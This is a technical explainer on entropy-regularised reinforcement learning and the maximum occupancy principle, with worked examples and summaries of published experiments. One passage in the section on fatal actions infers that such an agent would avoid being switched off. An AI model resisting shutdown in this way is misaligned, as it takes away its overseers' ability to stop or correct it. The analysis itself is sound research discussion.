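The landslide example suggests that an entropy bonus protects an agent against changes in its world. In *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019), Eysenbach and Levine showed that maximising reward plus entropy doesn't maximise expected reward, but is the best solution to certain problems in which the reward varies. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021), they set out which disturbances the bonus protects against, using α = 1 in their analysis.

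Their first theorem is about changes to the reward. An adversary sees the policy and then replaces the reward r with another reward r̃ from a permitted set. The theorem equates the agent's expected reward under the worst permitted r̃ with its original reward plus entropy. For a single decision, r̃ is permitted if

ln Σ exp( r(a) − r̃(a) ) ≤ ε,

where ε is the adversary's budget.

We can apply this to the five roads, treated as one choice. Let ε = ln 5, so that the unchanged reward just fits within the budget. The adversary can then make one road worse only if it makes others better. Its best attack is to lower the reward of each road by ln(5π(a)), which hurts roads the agent uses often and improves those it rarely uses. The worst-case reward works out as the normal reward plus the entropy, minus ln 5. (The constant doesn't affect which policy is best.)

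| Policy | Normal reward | Entropy | Worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the paying road | 1.00 | 0 | −0.61 |
| Softmax with α = 1 | 0.40 | 1.50 | 0.30 |
| All five roads equally | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.20 |

The softmax policy has the best worst case of any policy over the permitted set of changes, but that set oddly excludes a simple landslide. If the rewarded road loses 10 and the other four stay the same, the change exceeds the budget of ln 5. Including it requires raising ε to about 10, which lowers the softmax policy's guarantee to −8.1. The policy's actual average after the landslide is −3.6, compared with −9 for an agent that always takes the rewarded road. The entropy bonus helps here, but the guarantee is exact only for the worst change in the set and is loose for this one.

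The second theorem covers changes to the transition probabilities, such as a floor that becomes slippery. It comes with an important condition. To do well on a reward r in many possible worlds, the agent must train on a different, more pessimistic reward,

r̄ = (1/T) ln r(s,a) + H(S′|s,a),

where T is the number of steps and r must be positive. The logarithm punishes low rewards heavily. The second term favours actions with uncertain outcomes, which Eysenbach and Levine expect to be harder for an adversary to exploit. They stress that an agent is not robust with respect to the reward it trained on. Computing r̄ also requires knowledge of the transition probabilities, unless the randomness is the same everywhere and the term can be dropped.

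The theorem then gives a lower bound on what the agent gets in the worst permitted world:

worst-case reward plus entropy ≥ exp( J(r̄) + ln T ),

where J(r̄) is the expected sum of r̄ and action entropy in the original world. The adversary can spend its budget on large changes in a few places or small changes in many. The budget is at least as large as the policy's entropy summed over all steps, so a higher α allows larger disturbances.

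As printed, the inequality appears to lack a term for the size of the disturbance. Suppose an agent has a single step and flips a coin between two actions that each give a reward of 1 and lead to the same state. The right-hand side is exp(ln 2) = 2, but the agent's reward plus entropy is only 1.69, even without a disturbance. Subtracting ε inside the exponential fixes this example. With that correction, each extra nat of disturbance divides the guaranteed reward by 2.7.

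The logarithm in r̄ makes the bound even looser when rewards are uneven. Two steps that pay 1.99 and 0.01 add up to 2, but the bound replaces that sum with 2 × √(1.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.28, before accounting for any entropy or disturbance. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining why these agents tend to be robust than for predicting how well one will perform.

Eysenbach and Levine also tested the idea on a simulated robot that pushes a puck to a goal. They trained it without obstacles and then put a barrier in the way. The policy trained on reward alone had learned a single route and almost always hit the barrier, while the policy trained with an entropy bonus had learned many routes and often got around it. This resembles the landslide example, except that the designers could see that the reward-only policy would take the route the barrier blocks. They report that the agent becomes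 robust only when α is relatively large, and they don't claim that an entropy bonus is the best method for robustness.

### When the task needs precision

A large α is a problem when only a few actions work. Zhang and colleagues show this with an example in which actions are numbers between −1 and 1. In the first state, negative actions lead to a good state and all others lead to a bad state. In the good state, actions between −0.1 and 0.1 give a reward of 1, and all others give −20. In the bad state, every action gives −1.

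A reward maximiser goes to the good state and picks an action near zero. With α = 1 and γ = 0.99, however, the soft values seen from the first state are −0.60 for the good state and −0.30 for the bad one. To earn the reward, the agent must limit itself to a tenth of the available actions. This reduces its entropy by ln 10 = 2.30 nats, which is more than the difference of 2 in reward. The bad state is more attractive because the agent's actions there make no difference, so it can act completely at random.

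As with the roads, there is a threshold. The agent prefers the bad state only if α exceeds 2/ln 10 ≈ 0.87, so it would not do so at the usual setting of 0.2. But only the ratio of α to the reward matters, so dividing all rewards by five would make the agent prefer the bad state even at α = 0.2.

In the experiment, soft actor-critic went to the bad state almost every time. Zhang and colleagues also ran PPO, a common algorithm, without an entropy bonus, and it learned to go to the good state. The exact softmax policy would choose the bad state only 57% of the time, so the bell curve may cause some of the failure, because it can't easily divide its probability between the two halves.

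Zhang and colleagues then prove a more general result for any state in any MDP with continuous actions. A designer can insert extra states after it that make any chosen policy, even the worst possible one, the best under reward plus entropy, without changing the best policy under reward alone. Each extra state has two ranges of actions, one leading to the original next state and the other to a dead end. By changing the widths of the ranges and the reward at the dead end, the designer can give the extra state any soft value. The failure is a property of the best policy under reward plus entropy, so it doesn't come from too little training or exploration.

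This proves that a designer can build such traps for a particular α, but not how often they occur in real tasks. To investigate that, Zhang and colleagues compared soft actor-critic with PPO on six simulated control tasks, with five runs each. Soft actor-critic did worse on three: a vehicle following a path at high speed, a drone with four rotors, and a four-legged robot. The drone is the clearest case. Soft actor-critic quickly learned to fly it with simplified physics but failed every time with realistic physics, where PPO succeeded.

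To test whether entropy caused the problem, they trained a second critic that left out future entropy. In a state where the vehicle was about to leave the path, this critic assigned the highest values to a small range of actions that would have steered it back. The ordinary soft critic assigned higher values to a broad range of other actions. They then built a variant, SAC-AdaEnt, in which the actor follows the second critic wherever the two critics disagree strongly. The table gives average returns, where higher is better, and their standard deviations.

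| Algorithm | Vehicle | Drone | Hopper (one-legged robot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic, α = 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| Soft actor-critic, α adjusted automatically | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |

The improvement on the drone is fairly convincing, but the evidence on the vehicle is weaker because the runs vary so much. SAC-AdaEnt still rewards randomness in the present action and removes only the value of later randomness, so the results suggest that future entropy causes the trouble. Adjusting α automatically helped on the vehicle and hurt on the drone, probably because a single α for all states can't be low at the critical moments and high elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues present the variant as a test of their explanation. They don't recommend it as a practical algorithm, because comparing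 the two critics properly is unrealistic when there are many action dimensions.

On the other three tasks, soft actor-critic did better than PPO. In one, an agent has to get round a wall to reach a goal. PPO moved straight towards the goal, got stuck in front of the wall and became less random as training went on, so it never found the way round. The entropy bonus, which can make an agent miss a narrow set of good actions, here kept soft actor-critic trying other actions until it reached the goal.

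The two sets of results are compatible because Eysenbach and Levine study what happens when the world changes after training, while Zhang and colleagues study how much reward the agent earns in the world it trained in. Both effects grow with α, so a drone that needs exact thrust in an unpredictable wind may have no value of α that gives it both enough robustness and enough precision.

### Entropy bonuses and language models

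A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so its actions are tokens and its policy gives the probability of each next token. In reinforcement learning, it might receive a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. As with any reward maximiser, nothing in this reward stops the model from settling on a single answer to each question. If it settles too early, it stops trying alternatives that might work better on harder questions. An entropy bonus would keep its answers varied, but the number of possible actions is enormous.

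Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and only one is right. The wrong tokens together have a soft value of α ln 99,999 = 11.5α, so they outweigh the right one once α exceeds 0.087. With four unrewarded roads, the threshold was 0.72. If all 500 tokens of an answer must be right, the threshold falls to 0.00017. Allowing ten acceptable tokens at each step raises it only to 0.00022. This is the drone's problem on a larger scale, because almost all the variety available to the model is nonsense.

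A common alternative is to penalise the KL divergence from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this training. Blumenthal, Claussen and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics*, describe the maximum-entropy principle in this more general form, as choosing the distribution that fits the data and stays closest to a reference distribution. The soft value of a question becomes

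V = α ln Σ π₀(y) exp( r(y)/α ),

where the sum runs over all complete answers y and π₀(y) is the probability that the reference model gives answer y. Nonsense now counts for very little, because the reference model hardly ever produces it. If the reference model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, the trained model does so more than half the time as long as α is below 1/ln 4 = 0.72. That is the same threshold as at the fork in the road, and it doesn't depend on the size of the vocabulary or the length of the answer. Among the correct answers, the trained model keeps the proportions of the reference model, so it stays only as varied as the reference model already was.

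## The maximum occupancy principle in a grid world with food

Soft actor-critic still needs a reward. The maximum occupancy principle (MOP) removes the reward and leaves the agent only entropy to maximise. Such an agent behaves randomly in an open space where nothing can go wrong, but in a world where it can starve, it stores energy, roams widely and heads straight for food when it is hungry. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues presented this result in *Nature Communications* in 2024 in support of the principle. Kiefer points out that the agent seeks rewards in order to stay alive and keep exploring, which reverses the usual view that agents explore in order to find rewards.

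### From occupying paths to entropy

An agent that starts in state s₀ and follows a path of actions a₀, a₁, … and states s₁, s₂, … gets the return

R = Σₜ γᵗ [ −α ln π(aₜ|sₜ) − β ln p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) ],

where α is above zero and β is zero or more. The average of R over all possible paths is the action-state path entropy V(s) from the ring example. A MOP agent follows the policy that makes V as large as possible in every state.

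Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues derive the logarithm from the idea that an agent "occupies" a path by following it. They write C(p) for the gain from a path with probability p and impose four conditions:

1. The gain depends only on the probability.
2. It falls as the probability rises, so the agent gains more from a rare path than from a common one.
3. It changes smoothly with the probability.
4. It is additive: the average gain from a two-step path equals the average gain from the first step plus the average gain from the second.

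Only C(p) = −k ln p, with k a positive constant, meets all four. The average gain is then an entropy.

Additivity is the condition that most narrows the choice of function. For example, C(p) = 1 − p meets the first three conditions but isn't additive. With this function, a fair coin toss gains 1/2 on average, so two tosses counted separately gain 1. Counted as a whole, the two tosses have four possible paths, each with a probability of 1/4, and the gain is only 3/4. With −ln p the two totals are equal, because 2 ln 2 = ln 4.

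For a path of two certain steps, additivity requires C(1) = C(1) + C(1), so C(1) = 0 and a certain path gains nothing. For a step of probability t followed by an equal choice among n options, additivity gives C(t/n) = C(t) + C(1/n). Differentiating with respect to t shows that the product tC′(t) has the same value at t/n as at t. Given smoothness, the product must be the same at every t, so C must be a logarithm.

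The result also covers discounting. Suppose that after each step the path continues with probability γ and ends otherwise. Entropy is again the only measure for which the gain over these paths of random length equals the discounted sum of the gains at each step.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues conclude that path entropy is the only reasonable way to make the principle precise. The theorem supports a narrower claim. It concerns the joint probability of an action and the next state, so it singles out equal weights, α = β. They introduce unequal weights afterwards as a generalisation, and most of their experiments use α = 1 and β = 0. (In a deterministic world, as on the firm ring, β makes no difference.)

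One can also reject the fourth condition, because state-visitation entropy is a natural reading of "occupying space" and doesn't add up over steps as it requires. Path entropy depends on how unlikely each step is from the present state, not on past visits, so an agent that wanders randomly between the same few cells for ever keeps gaining path entropy at the same rate.

### The best policy and how to compute it

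Since path entropy adds up over steps, its value obeys a Bellman equation, which links each state to the states that can follow it:

V(s) = α H(A|s) + Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a), with Q(s,a) = β H(S′|s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′).

The last sum runs over all next states s′. Maximising over the policy works just as it did for the soft value in soft actor-critic, and gives

π*(a|s) = exp( Q(s,a)/α ) / Z(s) and V*(s) = α ln Z(s),

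where Z(s) is the sum of exp(Q(s,a)/α) over all actions available in s. Here Q contains no reward, only the uncertainty of the next state and the variety that comes later. The policy depends only on the ratio β/α, since doubling both weights doubles every value and leaves the behaviour unchanged.

A program can find V* by setting every value to zero and then repeatedly computing new values from the current ones. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that this always works when γ is below 1. Starting from zero, the values never go down, because entropies are never negative. They also can't grow without limit, because the agent can't collect more than a fixed amount of entropy per step, so they must settle. Any other starting values lead to the same result, because their effect shrinks by at least a factor of γ in every round.

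The solution is also the best possible policy. Ruling out an action in advance removes a positive term from Z(s), which can't raise the value of any state. A MOP agent therefore gives every available action a nonzero probability, including fatal ones.

### Two safe actions and a fatal one

Take an agent that has three actions while it is alive. Two of them keep it alive and the third kills it. With α = 1 and β = 0, each safe action has Q = γV, and the fatal one has Q = 0 because a dead agent has no choices left. The value of being alive is therefore

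V = ln( 2e^(γV) + 1 ),

and the agent picks the fatal action with probability 1/(2e^(γV) + 1), which equals e^(−V).

An agent with γ = 0 ignores the future. It chooses its three actions with equal probability and has a 1/3 chance of dying at each step. At γ = 0.5, V is 1.76 nats and the chance of dying at each step is 17%. At γ = 0.9, V is 6.94 nats and the chance is about 0.1%.

This caution grows with the number of steps the agent has left. At γ = 0.9, the first three rounds of the iteration give values of 1.10, 1.85 and 2.45 nats for agents with one, two and three steps left. These agents pick the fatal action 33%, 16% and 9% of the time.

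The objective has no term for survival, but maximising future variety is enough to make the agent preserve itself. The agent could raise its present action entropy from 0.70 to 1.10 nats by using all three actions equally, but it would then soon lose the variety of all later steps.

This only works well if the agent has choices while it stays alive. With one safe action instead of two, the equation becomes V = ln(e^(γV) + 1), and at γ = 0.9 the agent picks the fatal action 16% of the time, because always picking the safe one would give it no variety.

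The same reasoning applies to any absorbing state, and Moreno-Bote and colleagues mention empty batteries, dehydration and severe injuries as examples. One can infer that a MOP agent would also avoid being switched off, if its model of the world represents "off" as a state with one action and no way back. If the third action only switched the agent off for ten steps, the agent would choose it 0.8% of the time at γ = 0.9, which is more often than it chooses death but still far less than a third of the time.

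Moreno-Bote and colleagues argue that an infinite penalty for death would produce a deterministic policy that keeps the agent as far from danger as possible, while a MOP agent varies its behaviour and excludes only the transitions into terminal states. In fact, the best MOP policy gives the fatal action a small probability. At γ = 0.9, the agent in the example lives for about 1,030 steps on average and then kills itself. With an infinite penalty it would never do so, and it could still alternate between the two safe actions, but unlike MOP, the penalty would give it no reason to vary them.

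### Absolute and relative entropy

A KL penalty, like the one that keeps a language model close to its reference model, might look like a harmless substitute for entropy. Suppose that the agent minimises the KL divergence from a uniform policy over its available actions. Its gain at each step is then

−D(π‖uniform) = H(A|s) − ln |A(s)|,

where |A(s)| is the number of available actions. If every state had the same number of actions, this would only subtract a constant. But the agent in the example has three actions while it is alive and one when it is dead.

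With the KL divergence, it dies a third of the time at every γ. The highest possible gain is zero, and the agent reaches it in any state by acting uniformly. A dead agent reaches it too, since its single action is already uniform. The equation for the value of being alive becomes

V = ln( (2e^(γV) + 1)/3 ),

and its solution is V = 0. Looking further ahead makes no difference when there is nothing to lose. Subtracting ln 3 while the agent is alive and ln 1 when it is dead removes exactly the advantage that life had over death.

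Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found the same in a simulated world with food, where an agent with this objective walked at random and died quickly. They also describe how to restore the survival drive by comparing the agent with the same list of actions in every state, including death. In the example, a dead agent would then lose ln 3 nats at every step, or 10.99 nats in total at γ = 0.9. Being alive would still be worth 6.94 nats more than being dead. They find this fix hard to justify because the reference policy would include actions that a dead agent can't take.

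Their objection is reasonable, but the repair shows that using absolute entropy requires somebody to decide what counts as one option. An agent needs that definition to compare the number of options in different states, and so to prefer life to death on grounds of variety.

### One action under ten names

Suppose we list the fatal action ten times under different names and change nothing else, as with the four lanes of the rewarded road. The equation becomes V = ln(2e^(γV) + 10), and the agent dies with probability 10e^(−V). At γ = 0.9 this is about 0.9%, roughly nine times as high as before.

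Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, describe this problem for agents that maximise reward plus action entropy. They propose to replace action entropy with the entropy of the next state. An identity shows what this changes when α = β = 1:

H(A|s) + H(S′|s,A) = H(S′|s) + H(A|s,S′).

The left side is what a MOP agent collects per step. The last term on the right is the uncertainty about which action the agent took once we know where it ended up. Ten actions that lead to the same state add to this term, which next-state entropy leaves out. Baram and colleagues built algorithms that reduce such redundancy, and report that the algorithms work in an artificial environment with many redundant actions, in Atari games and in simulated robots.

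In the survival example, next-state entropy makes the number of names irrelevant, but the two safe actions now also count as one because they lead to the same state.

| What the agent maximises | Death per step, γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action entropy, three actions | 33% | 17% | 0.1% |
| Action entropy, fatal action listed ten times | 83% | 54% | 0.9% |
| Minus the KL divergence from uniform, three actions | 33% | 33% | 33% |
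| Next-state entropy, any number of names | 50% | 38% | 16% |

The last row is a fault only if the safe actions really differ. Treating them as one is correct if they are two names for standing still, but if one is singing and the other is whistling, the agent has lost some real variety because the state doesn't record what it did. Adding the last sound to the state would fix this and bring the probability of death at γ = 0.9 back to 0.1%. But then the result would depend on how finely we describe states, and listing ten kinds of death as separate states would raise the risk again.

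A third option is to give each name a weight. If each of the ten names for the fatal action counts for a tenth in Z(s), the probability returns to 0.1%, and surviving keeps its advantage over dying. But the weights must come from outside the theory, just as a reward would.

The problem may not matter much for survival. At γ = 0.99, the chance of choosing death is below 10⁻²⁹ per step, whether the fatal action has one name or ten. The names have a larger effect on where the agent goes. If two safe rooms differ only in that every movement in the second has two names, an agent that must pick one room permanently values the second ln 2/(1 − γ) nats more. At γ = 0.9, it picks the second room with odds of 512 to 1, and a longer horizon strengthens the preference.

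Moreno-Bote and colleagues describe a similar case, the paradox of the "grand roulette", in which a gambler who follows the principle finds a roulette table with a huge number of possible bets and plays forever. They treat it as a limiting case that helps to distinguish between theories. The paradox also depends on counting actions, since a thousand ways to place a chip are worth ln 1,000 = 6.91 nats a turn, no matter how little the gambler cares about the money.

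Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues connect the set of available actions with affordances, a term from psychology for what a situation allows an animal to do. They leave open how an agent would find out which actions are available. The body of an animal or robot largely determines these actions, since its joints have a limited range, but in a simulation the designer chooses them. The claim that under MOP "the problem of defining a reward function vanishes" is too optimistic, because a designer who chooses the actions and the absorbing states still decides much of what the agent will pursue.

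### Four rooms with food

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested the principle in a grid of four rooms. Each room has 5 × 5 cells, and four openings connect the rooms in a ring, which makes 104 locations. Food sits in one corner of each room. The agent can move to any of the eight neighbouring cells or stay where it is, but it can't choose to walk into a wall, so it has nine actions in the middle of a room and four in a corner.

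Every step costs one unit of energy. Food adds a fixed amount, the food gain, up to a maximum store of 100 units, and an agent with no energy is dead. A state consists of a location and an energy level, so 104 locations and 101 energy levels give 10,504 states. That is few enough to compute all the values directly, which is not possible for the walking robot in the next section.

The MOP agent had α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.99. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared it with two others:

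- A random walker picked each available action with equal probability.
- A survival-reward agent got a reward of 1 for every step alive, plus a reward 100,000 times smaller for reaching food. To give it some variety, they made it pick a random action 45% of the time, a rate at which it survived as well as the MOP agent.

All three agents started in the middle of the same room, and an episode lasted up to 50,000 steps. The MOP agent built up its energy and used it to travel through all four rooms. It visited every location at least once per episode, except when the food gain was small. The survival-reward agent spent most of its time near one food source and on average didn't cover the whole grid. The random walker starved before it had visited much of the grid. These differences held over a wide range of food gains.

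The MOP agent gives up some variety to eat, because the food is in corners. It can collect up to ln 9 = 2.20 nats a step in the middle of a room, but at most ln 4 = 1.39 in a corner. It still goes to the corners because eating keeps its later choices open.

When its energy store is full, the agent moves about freely. With five units left and food within reach, it walks towards the food with little or no randomness, and in some cells near the corners it effectively uses a single action.

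An objective that rewards randomness can produce nearly deterministic behaviour, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the agent has just enough energy to reach the food. If it wanders off, it has at most five more free choices, worth no more than 5 ln 9 ≈ 11 nats. If it eats, it can live for a long time. Even if it moved only among the four cells around the food, it would collect ln 4 nats a step, which adds up to about 139 nats at γ = 0.99. The probability of each action depends exponentially on its value, so a gap of more than 100 nats makes a wrong step practically impossible.

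### What the comparison shows

The survival-reward agent takes random actions 45% of the time, whether it is full or about to starve, so it has to stay close to food. The MOP agent saves its random actions for moments when mistakes do little harm. The experiment is good evidence that adjusting randomness to the situation lets an agent roam more widely for the same lifespan.

The grid-world comparison is weaker evidence that an agent has to value variety instead of survival. A survival-reward agent with an action-entropy bonus would also adjust its randomness, since a reward of 1 per step alive only adds a reason not to starve. A survival-reward agent with neither random moves nor the small food reward would be indifferent between all the ways of staying alive, including some that cover the whole grid. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues added the food reward to break such ties and bring out typical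 reward-seeking behaviour, so some of the lingering near food may come from this choice.

The MOP agent covers the grid because it stays alive and keeps moving, not because it maximises coverage. Even a random walker would almost certainly reach all 104 locations in 50,000 steps if it couldn't starve.

When Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues gave the agent nine actions in every cell, including those next to walls, its pattern of visits changed. The agent then had as many choices in a corner as in the middle of a room, so it had one less reason to stay away from walls. Similarly, whether there was a causal entropic force on a row of cells depended on whether blocked moves counted as actions.

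In a separate experiment, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested whether an observer could tell a MOP agent from one that values food. An agent that maximised a food reward plus action entropy ate often when α was small and rarely when α was large. A MOP agent with no reward ate often when its energy store was small, because it was never far from starving, and rarely when the store was large. The curve of eating frequency against store size looks much like the curve against α.

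They conclude that an agent can show goal-directed behaviour without a reward. The result also poses a problem for inverse reinforcement learning. If an observer saw only how often the MOP agent with the small store ate, a reward for food would explain its behaviour well. The observer could distinguish the two explanations by enlarging the store, since an agent that values food for its own sake would have no reason to eat much less.

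### A room where actions do nothing

In another version of the grid, the agent's actions in one of the rooms have no effect on where it goes. There, it stays put or moves to a random neighbouring cell, with each outcome equally likely. This is a spatial version of the "noisy TV" problem, in which an agent that seeks surprise gets stuck in front of a screen showing random noise.

The agent still has up to nine actions in the noisy room, and all of them count towards path entropy even though they make no difference. At β = 0 it therefore loses no variety by being there, and its only reason to leave is that it can't steer towards food. With β above zero, each step in the middle of the noisy room adds as much as β ln 9 = 2.20β nats that the agent can't get in the other rooms.

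*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* isolates this attraction in an example where the agent makes one choice and then stays forever in the state it reaches. One action, READ, leads to a state that reveals an unknown fact about the world. The other, NOISE, leads to one of two states at random and reveals nothing. With α = β = 1, NOISE gets a weight of e^(ln 2) = 2 and READ a weight of 1, so the agent chooses READ only a third of the time, whatever its discount factor. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe the same two-to-one preference for an action with two possible outcomes over an action with one.

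In the grid, however, getting stuck in the noisy room makes it harder for the agent to find food reliably. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found that the agent spent more time in the room as β increased and less as γ increased. Far-sighted agents stayed away because of this risk.

A simplified version shows how the two effects balance. Suppose the agent must settle in one of two rooms for good. In both it collects c nats of action entropy per step. The noisy room adds βc, but the agent starves there with probability h per step. With α = 1, the quiet room is worth c/(1 − γ) and the noisy one (1 + β)c/(1 − γ(1 − h)). The noisy room is better only if

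h < β(1 − γ)/γ.

With β = 0.3, one of the values in the experiment, the agent accepts a risk of up to 3.3% per step at γ = 0.9 but only 0.3% at γ = 0.99, so making the horizon ten times as long cuts the risk it accepts to about a tenth. The thresholds will differ in the actual grid, because the agent can also enter the noisy room with a full store and try to leave before the store runs low.

Only the danger of starvation keeps such an agent away from noise. It already knows the transition probabilities, so it has nothing to learn in the noisy room, but the term −ln p(s′|s,a) does not shrink with repeated visits. If the agent did not need to eat, any β above zero would make the noisy room the better place at every γ.

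Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues don't regard the attraction as a flaw. They see β as a way to model different attitudes to risk, and they cite a study in which people also preferred noisy screens under certain conditions. They add that a room may look random only because the agent has limited knowledge of it. An agent that can learn could reduce this ignorance through experience, but not real noise. The MOP objective treats the two cases alike when the probabilities are the same. It also assumes that the agent sees its full state, which *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* does not.

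## Maximum occupancy with a predator, a moving body and a neural network

A program could compute the value of every state in the four-room grid. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also tried the principle in worlds where this is harder, and a later study applied it to a network of artificial neurons. The table shows how much of the exact calculation was still possible in each experiment.

| Experiment | What the state contains | How the program found the values | Did the agent have the transition probabilities? |
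|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse and cat | Two positions and an energy level (12,870 states) | For every state | Yes |
| Agent and pet | Two positions and a fence (1,250 states) | For every state | Yes |
| Cart-pole | Four continuous numbers | At 1.8 million grid points, with interpolation between them | Yes |
| Four-legged robot | At least 27 continuous numbers | Neural networks trained by trial and error | No |
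| Network of 100 neurons | 100 continuous numbers | A neural network that reads 20 of them | Yes |

### A mouse, a cat and two ways round

The agent is a mouse that shares a grid with a cat. The grid has a home that the cat can't enter, food in a far corner and an obstacle in between. The mouse loses one unit of energy per step, and reaching the food restores its energy to the maximum of 15. It dies if it starves or if the cat lands on its cell. The cat moves at random under a fixed rule that favours steps towards the mouse. A step straight at the mouse is about 55 times as likely as a step straight away from it.

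The MOP mouse's objective has no terms for food or cats. With α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.98, the mouse often teased the cat and then led it round the obstacle, which left the food unguarded. It kept away from the cat when it had plenty of energy and risked capture when it was close to starving.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared the MOP mouse with a survival-reward agent that took 6% of its actions at random, which gave it the same average lifetime as the mouse. They counted full circuits of the obstacle in 70 episodes of 500 steps each. The MOP mouse went clockwise and anticlockwise almost equally often, while up to 90% of the survival-reward agent's circuits were clockwise.

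The softmax policy accounts for much of this difference. If one way round is worth 0.1 nats more than the other, a MOP agent takes it 52% of the time, while an agent that picks the highest-value action takes it every time, apart from its random moves. As in the four rooms, a survival-reward agent with an action-entropy bonus would probably use both routes too. The variety brings the mouse no benefit here, because the cat never learns its habits. An unpredictable mouse might live longer against a cat that did.

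### A pet behind a fence

In another grid, of 5 × 5 cells, the agent shares the space with a pet that moves at random. A fence along the middle column can confine the pet to one side, but the agent can walk through the fence. The agent can open or close it with a lever in one corner. There is no food and no death. Because the pet's position is part of the state, an agent with β above zero gains when it can't predict the pet's next move.

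The fence was open about half the time at β = 0. This share rose with β, and at β = 1 the fence was nearly always open. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism, since the agent gives up some of its own action entropy and the pet gets more freedom.

The sacrifice is very small, though. At the lever, the agent can stay, make one of three moves or work the lever. If it never closes the fence, it loses at most ln 5 − ln 4 = 0.22 nats per step there. A randomly wandering agent spends about 3% of its time in that corner, so the average loss is below 0.01 nats per step. The pet's next position has an average entropy of 1.95 nats when it can use the whole arena and 1.67 nats when the fence confines it to two columns. At β = 1, an open fence gives the agent 0.28 nats per step more than a closed one. The agent isn't selfish at β = 0 either, because the fence doesn't affect its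 own options and it works the lever as randomly as it does everything else.

The agent opens the fence because it values the pet's unpredictability, through the same term that attracts it to a noisy room. "Altruism" is therefore not a fair name for this behaviour. The agent would do the same for a ball that rolled about with the same probabilities. It would also let out a pet that was frightened of open space, but it would gain nothing by opening the fence for a pet that always took the same path to its bed. An agent that cared about the pet's freedom would have to count the pet's choices, whether or not it could predict them.

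### A pole that swings instead of standing still

The cart-pole task adds realistic physics. An episode ends when the cart reaches either end of its track or the pole leans more than 36 degrees, compared with 12 degrees in the usual version. Every 0.02 seconds, the agent pushes the cart left or right, weakly or strongly, or does nothing.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues count this among the examples they can solve exactly, but the values are approximate because the program computed them for 31 settings each of position, speed, angle and angular speed, and interpolated between these points.

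The MOP agent used much of the track and kept swinging the pole from side to side, which the paper describes as dancing. The survival-reward agent held the pole nearly upright and let the cart drift around the middle of the track.

A MOP agent can let the pole lean because it can correct the lean later. Suppose that, near the limits, four of its five actions would end the episode and the fifth leads to a future with a value of 20 nats. The agent picks a fatal action with a probability of 4/(4 + e²⁰), or about 8 in a billion. Further from the limits, mistakes matter little, so it pushes more or less at random. With γ = 0.98, it looks about 50 steps ahead, or one second.

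The survival-reward agent's caution is harder to explain. Without randomness, it earns 1 per step at any angle from which it can recover, so an upright pole is worth no more than a leaning one. The interpolation may be responsible, because it blends the values of living and dead states near the limits and makes leaning look dangerous. A second comparison avoids this problem by having the survival-reward agent take enough random actions to match the MOP agent's lifetime. This randomness gave it a real reason to stay away from the limits, and it still showed little variety.

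In another test, pushes on the right half of the track failed with probability η. Agents with β = 0 avoided this half more as η increased. Agents spent more time there as β increased, which sometimes shortened their life expectancy considerably. At β = 1, they spent the most time there at an intermediate η, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe as a form of stochastic resonance, an effect in which a moderate amount of noise works best. The entropy formula predicts such a peak, because a push that fails with probability η adds −η ln η − (1 − η) ln(1 − η) nats, which is zero if pushes always work or always fail and highest, at 0.69, if half fail.

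### A robot that learns to walk without a reward

The four-legged robot, a standard simulated body called Ant, has too many possible states for any program to list. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues trained it with soft actor-critic and set the reward to zero, so the algorithm maximised action entropy alone (α = 1, β = 0). An episode ended after 5,000 steps, or earlier if the robot "died" because its torso fell below a height of 0.3 or rose above 1.0. They trained five agents for 3 million steps each, with γ = 0.999, and tested each one 100 times.

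The robot learned to keep its balance and walk around. Sometimes it jumped, spun or moved its legs up and down. A survival-reward agent, again with enough random actions to match the MOP agent's lifetime, stayed closer to its starting point and often hardly moved. In another comparison by Moreno-Bote and colleagues, a robot rewarded for speed to the right ended up only running to the right. This is weak evidence against rewards in general, because that reward favours a single direction.

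In the version with food, the robot started with 200 units of energy and used one per step. The food source was about 2.8 from the starting point. The robot gained 25 units of energy whenever it was within 0.5 of the food, and could store up to 400. The MOP robot went straight to the food, then made random excursions from it. It reached the food sooner than the survival-reward agents and by more varied paths. One of the five survival-reward agents often failed to reach the food, and Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues excluded it from the analysis, which if anything favours the survival-reward agents in the comparison.

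They also added noise to one half of the arena. With 1% noise, agents with β = 0 had no clear preference, while agents with β above zero preferred the noisy half. Noise of 5% or 7% makes falls more likely, and agents with β at or near zero avoided the noisy half at those levels. The preference for noise again grew with β. The entropy bonus was the same at all noise levels, because each coordinate of the state moved up or down with equal probability, however far it moved.

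### When staying alive is worth less than dying

With a finite number of actions, entropy is never negative, so a living agent can't do worse than a dead one. This guarantee fails for continuous actions. If an agent draws a torque uniformly from a range of width w, the entropy is ln w, which is negative when w is below 1.

The robot has eight motors, and each torque can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. If it chooses all eight uniformly at random, their entropy is 8 ln 2 = 5.55 nats. If it uses only half of each range, the entropy is zero, and if it uses a quarter, the entropy is −5.55 nats. A dead robot has a value of zero. A robot that could stay upright only by keeping each torque within a quarter of its range would therefore get a higher value by falling over at once.

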